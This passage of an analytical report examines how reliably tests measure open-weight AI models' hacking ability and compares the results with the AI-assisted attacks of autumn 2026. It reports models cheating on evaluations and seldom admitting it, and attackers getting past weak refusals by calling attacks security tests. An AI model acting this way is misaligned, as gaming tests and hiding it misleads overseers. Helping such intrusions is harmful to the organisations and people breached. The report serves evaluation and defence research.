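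Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models precisely, but they do show that an allegedly distilled model can do well on unfamiliar tasks. They can't show how much distillation helped or hurt, because outsiders don't know which outputs, if any, Z.ai used. A developer could measure this by training two copies of a model, one with another model's outputs and one without, and testing both on public and private tasks.

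### Cheating

AISI says a model cheats when it reaches its goal through a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the scope of the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for answers.

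AISI used an AI monitor to search the records of its cyber tests for attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, all closed. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

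Attempts to cheat don't necessarily raise scores. AISI staff read the records before publishing results, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published scores. Staff can't rely on the models to report cheating, because when AISI asked about an attempt, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Cheating had a much larger effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the model extracted information about hidden tests or found source code containing the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave the model a time horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three figures reliable.

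In 2025, CAISI reviewed its older tests and found that some models had cheated. On Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved challenges by finding answers online in three cases, and o3 did so in one. On CVE-Bench, several closed models passed tasks without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. One model overwhelmed the server with data instead. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's tests, though attempts were common.

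CAISI has since moved its programming tests offline. In its cyber tests, models can still install software but can visit only approved websites. CAISI also rewrote unclear instructions, some of which had never told models that they couldn't look up the answers.

### How six models got their answers

The automatic grader for a capture-the-flag task usually checks only whether the model submitted the right string, called the flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) also checked how the model got it. They ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 240 challenges from four public collections.

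For each run, they worked out when the flag first appeared and whether the model had attacked the target before then. Two AI models judged the runs separately. Security researchers then reviewed a sample of 92 runs without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a real attack. The tested models recovered 1,056 flags in total. The table gives the results, with some counts calculated from the paper's other figures.

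| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out without a visible attack | 115 | 10.9% |
| Came across it without attacking | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Badly hidden flags were therefore a much bigger problem than memorised or published answers, but both kinds of model took shortcuts. In one run, V4-Pro couldn't download the file it needed, wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. In another, Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target and found the organisers' solution on GitHub.

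If only visible attacks count, every model's score falls by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (The paper gives these figures as percentages, but its totals fit only percentage points.) This rule is rather strict, since reasoning is a fair way to solve a code-breaking puzzle. Crediting the 115 answers that models reached by reasoning would reduce the average fall to about 12 points.

The share of flags with neither an attack nor valid reasoning behind them depended mostly on the challenges, ranging from 8.6% in one collection to 31.0% in Cybench. These figures can't be applied to AISI's hacking tasks, because those are different challenges and staff check the records for cheating.

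### Help that an attacker might not have

ExploitBench gives the model the source code and the fix for a known flaw. This is realistic for an attacker who studies newly published fixes, but the model doesn't have to find an unknown flaw. Lee and Brumley explain that the model also keeps credit for a milestone even if its next submission doesn't reach it again. A model can therefore earn points for several parts of an attack without making them work together.

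A test may also overstate the danger if its definition of success is too easy to meet. Lee and Brumley point out that CyberGym, the test on which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, mainly checks whether a model can use a known flaw to crash a program. Taking control of the program is much harder, as GLM-5.1's results on ExploitBench showed.

Success on single steps is also weak evidence that a model can complete a long attack. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, gets one try at each, and must complete them all. Its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, but they may also have to deal with the effects of earlier mistakes, which a set of separate tasks doesn't test.

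Short, self-contained tasks can overstate what a model can do by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as technically skilled as Claude Opus 4.6 on such tasks. In longer attack scenarios, GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but never completed a scenario, while Opus 4.6 did better. Even completing a cyber range can overstate the danger, because no security team is trying to stop the model. Biology has a similar gap between answering questions about laboratory work and doing it.

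### What testers have to gain

Almost everyone who tests these models has some interest in the result. CAISI is part of the US government, which may want Chinese models to look weak so that customers choose American ones, or to look dangerous so that restrictions seem justified. Chinese institutions have interests too. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and criticises the American campaign against it.

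Some of CAISI's results don't suit its government. It reported that V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most of the tests where it compared costs. It also found that none of the public attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2 while the model was working as an agent.

Developers want their models to look strong to customers and safe to regulators, and may benefit if a rival's model looks dangerous. They can also have control over outside testers. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information. Z.ai has no such control over someone who downloads GLM-5.2.

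Security companies sell protection, so they can benefit from alarming results. One of ExploitBench's two creators, David Brumley, also works for the security company Bugcrowd. This is a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't justify dismissing it. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 completed none of its long attacks, a result that does little to help sell protection. And when the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry got good results from GLM-5.2, eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) concluded that the model could help people with security analysis, but not that it matched Anthropic's Mythos models.

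One way to limit these biases is to choose the tests beforehand, as CAISI did for V4-Pro. This stops a tester from dropping inconvenient results, but the tester can still choose tests that it expects to favour one side.

Joint testing makes it harder for one institute to hide an inconvenient result or overlook a mistake. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and reported both that it completed no browser attacks and that it succeeded once on "The Last Ones". But Britain and the United States are allies, so a test that included a Chinese institute would be more convincing.

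Publishing the tasks lets outsiders find errors. Lee and Brumley released ExploitBench's code and full records of the public models' runs. But future models may be trained on the published material. CAISI suggests that testers publish the records for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest private.

### When an error cancels out

An error that raises two models' scores by the same amount doesn't change the gap between them. In the study by Milner and colleagues, counting only visible attacks lowered the six models' scores by similar amounts, and the largest and smallest drops differed by about 5 points. A difference of that size could reverse a 3-point lead but not a 30-point one. The models' ranking changed somewhat, mainly because some had similar scores.

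Other errors favour either open-weight or closed models. If open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do, those tests make the capability lag look too short. On Cybench, GPT-5 and o3 cheated by finding answers online. CAISI found no DeepSeek or Qwen model that had succeeded in the same way, so the cheating made open-weight models look slightly further behind than they were.

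Faulty grading can also hide a difference between models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a cybersecurity test that includes writing rules to detect attacks. On one part, the median open-weight model originally scored 0.63 and the median closed model scored 0.43. After rescoring, the open-weight median was still 0.63, but the closed median rose to 0.70.

An error that affects two models equally can still make both look more dangerous than they are. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 had the same planted route through AISI's Doing Life network. It probably didn't favour either model much, but it may have made both look more dangerous than they would be to a real company. The comparison could change if a security team were watching, because one model might be much better than the other at avoiding detection.

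## Has misuse in the world borne the tests out?

Misuse in hacking has mostly matched the tests. In autumn 2026, attackers used cheap open-weight models, among others, to break into neglected systems through familiar weaknesses, which is roughly what the tests suggested the models could do. For biology, there is hardly any real-world evidence to compare the tests with.

By then, open-weight models could solve many short hacking tasks and sometimes take over a small simulated network for tens of dollars, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had failed every attempt on AISI's best-defended range. If these results hold on real networks, attackers should be getting cheap, competent help against weakly defended systems and little help against well-secured ones.

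### The attacks of autumn 2026

Most of the evidence concerns agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that connect a language model to hacking tools, keep track of what it finds, and let it choose the next step. The best known, ARTEX, came out in July 2026, and its developer said it was for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one and sets a goal in ordinary language.

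Attackers were misusing the ARTEX framework by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November, whose text appears in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI said ARTEX let people with minimal expertise attack several organisations at once. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, attacks on financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

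The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in its own statement on 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the effects ranged from outages to compromised systems.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). At that pace it would receive about 1,600 in a month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. But the number of reports can rise faster than the number of attacks, for example if publicity prompts companies to check their systems. There was plenty of publicity, because attacks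 on Japanese and South Korean financial institutions caused national scandals, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, and the FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there were.

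### Old weaknesses, found faster

The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC also said that the tools gave attackers no capability beyond those of a typical attacker.

The NCSC also called the frameworks "an uplift in capability", but it was describing a gain in speed and scale. The frameworks search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. If a criminal working by hand tried 20 organisations a month and got into 5% of them, there would be one victim. A framework that tried 2,000 a month and got into only 1% would claim 20 victims, even though each attack was less likely to work.

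An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows that a model may need little direction. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how to explore the network or which services to attack. After 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a common type of flaw in a web application.

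Closed models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta provided similar evidence by accident over the summer, when they reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

This is consistent with the tests. The legal and security site Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which the open-weight Kimi K2.5 was competitive on structured hacking tasks but weaker than the best closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need to find and exploit flaws, the skills in which open-weight models are furthest behind.

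The victims fit the prediction less well. They reportedly include the European Commission, and the FBI's list of sectors includes defence, semiconductors and finance, which are not obvious examples of weak security. The FBI's explanation is that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main ones, such as supplier portals, old services and applications built by separate departments. A large organisation can protect its central systems well and still have dozens of these. AISI's hardest range is a small network, so an open-weight model's failure on it is only limited reassurance for a company with many forgotten systems.

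Real events can't yet confirm the other half of the prediction, that these models give little help against well-secured systems. The NCSC's statement that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen is consistent with that prediction. But attackers who can choose among thousands of targets will mostly pick easy ones, so the victims would look much the same even if the models could also break into harder targets.

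### How much of this involved open-weight models?

The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer illicit API access to models, so attackers who use them don't need an open-weight model. The NCSC does not say how many attacks relied on each.

According to the FBI's November alert, Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations that attackers were known to control, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, their fairly low cost, and the absence of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as a security test.

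Two of these reasons match earlier test results. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did well on Moonshot's hacking test, though the FBI doesn't say which versions attackers used. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse CAISI's technical tasks when no bad motive was stated.

The December warning doesn't name a model, and the Japanese figures don't distinguish between open-weight and closed models. CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, points to older open models such as DeepSeek's. Loui said these models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and an attacker who gets a refusal can often start a new session.

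Attackers can use an open-weight model without downloading it. ARTEX sends its requests to outside model providers, which can include DeepSeek or another company that hosts DeepSeek's models. These providers could in principle monitor attackers and close their accounts. For attackers who use a provider, low prices and weak refusals matter more directly than the freedom to download the weights, although open weights let many companies offer the same model and compete on price. None of the agencies says how many attackers ran a model on their own machines.

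Some of the attacks would probably have happened without open-weight models. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT models. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that give customers access to AI models, then using those keys to run further thefts. Stolen access can be free, but the developer can cut it off. Without open-weight models, such attacks would therefore probably be less reliable and more expensive, but they wouldn't end.

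The timing suggests that the software around the models mattered as well. Attackers were using older models, and the rise the NCSC describes began within about two months of ARTEX's release. This supports AISLE founder Stanislav Fort's argument that the system around a model can matter more than the model. But several stronger open-weight models came out in the same months, so the dates alone can't separate the two causes.

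ARTEX's developer could not take it back, just as developers cannot take back released model weights. He withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and modified versions remained. One count found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal.

### The same skills in defence

The skills people use to break into a system can also be used to find flaws so that its owner can fix them. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

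Horne was talking about AI in general, so the figure doesn't show how much open-weight models contributed. The best evidence of their skill on real software is still GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which started from known flaws.

### Biology has no comparable record

The warnings from the NCSC and the FBI are all about hacking, and none describes an attempt to use a model, open-weight or closed, in a biological attack. The public evidence on AI and biological weapons still comes mainly from question sets and trials, and no real events confirm or contradict it.

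Several things could explain the absence of such cases in these warnings. Models may not help novices much, as the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggested. They may help, but few people may want to make such a weapon. Or some people may have tried and failed without anyone noticing, since a failed private experiment has no victim to report it, unlike a hack, which the company usually discovers eventually.

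Even several attempts could easily remain unknown to the public. If five people had tried, and each attempt had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none would. To link a case to an open-weight model, investigators would also need the person's computer, records from a hosting company or a confession.

### Why misuse of downloaded models is hard to see

When someone misuses a closed model, its developer has a record of the requests. Anthropic has published analyses of how attackers use Claude. One attacker was a state-sponsored group that turned Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into an autonomous attack platform. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the classifiers that detect its highest-risk users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose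 open ones to avoid being watched.

Developers can't see how people use a model on a private machine, so counts of known cases can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 groups misuse closed models and another 100 misuse downloaded ones. If developers detect 30 of the first 100, and investigators identify the model in only 5 of the second, closed models will appear to be misused six times as often, though the true numbers are equal. A low count of known cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse of downloaded models is rare.

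The attacks investigators can see may also be unusual. ARTEX's control panel was open to the internet by default, and many operators never secured it, as McCarthy and Ramati (2026) explain in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, an analysis by the security company Wiz. If the FBI's finding about DeepSeek relies on exposed installations like these, it applies best to careless attackers. More careful ones might prefer other models or run their own.

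The same problem affects the finding that these attacks are noisy. Wiz tied one campaign to more than a dozen organisations partly because the agents labelled their work with words such as "pentest", short for penetration test. A quieter agent without such labels could pass for a human attacker. The NCSC expects that future frameworks may be harder to detect.

Counts of installations also need careful interpretation. The security company Censys found 1,465 machines running exposed copies of ARTEX (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). The larger figure of 8,427 covers almost six months, so it may include installations that have since disappeared. Some installations belong to researchers and security testers, and neither count includes installations hidden behind a firewall.

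People can also blame AI for too much. Large outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks in mid-November, just as the FBI issued its first alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of them.

Even the date of the rise is uncertain. On 3 November, British officials warned of many more attacks, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise to September. Both statements can be true, because incidents take time to investigate and attacks can increase by less than known flaws do. Investigators had also learned by then what ARTEX looks like, and may have recognised attacks they would previously have attributed to people.

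### Data that would allow a proper check

A proper check would need the same facts about every incident: which model and version the attacker used, whether the model ran on the attacker's own machine or through a provider, how much a person helped it, and how well the victim had secured the system. It would also need records of failed attempts, because a hundred break-ins would be a much higher success rate if attackers had tried 200 organisations than if they had tried 200,000.

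Some of this data is already privately held. Wiz obtained one operator's leaked logs and could compare them with the victim's system logs. Companies that host open-weight models could report how often they close accounts for hacking, as developers of closed models can. Police who seize an attacker's server could identify any model stored on it, which is one of the few ways to learn about models that people run privately.

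Decoy servers could measure failed attempts directly, because they record what an attacker does and no real victim has to come forward. Amazon used them to detect the ARTEX campaign, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Researchers could set up many decoy networks that differ only in how well they are secured, then track how often AI-driven attacks get into each kind. If the tests are a good guide, today's attackers should often get into the weak networks and rarely into the strong ones. Attacks on the strong ones should succeed more often some months after a new open-weight model solves a harder range.
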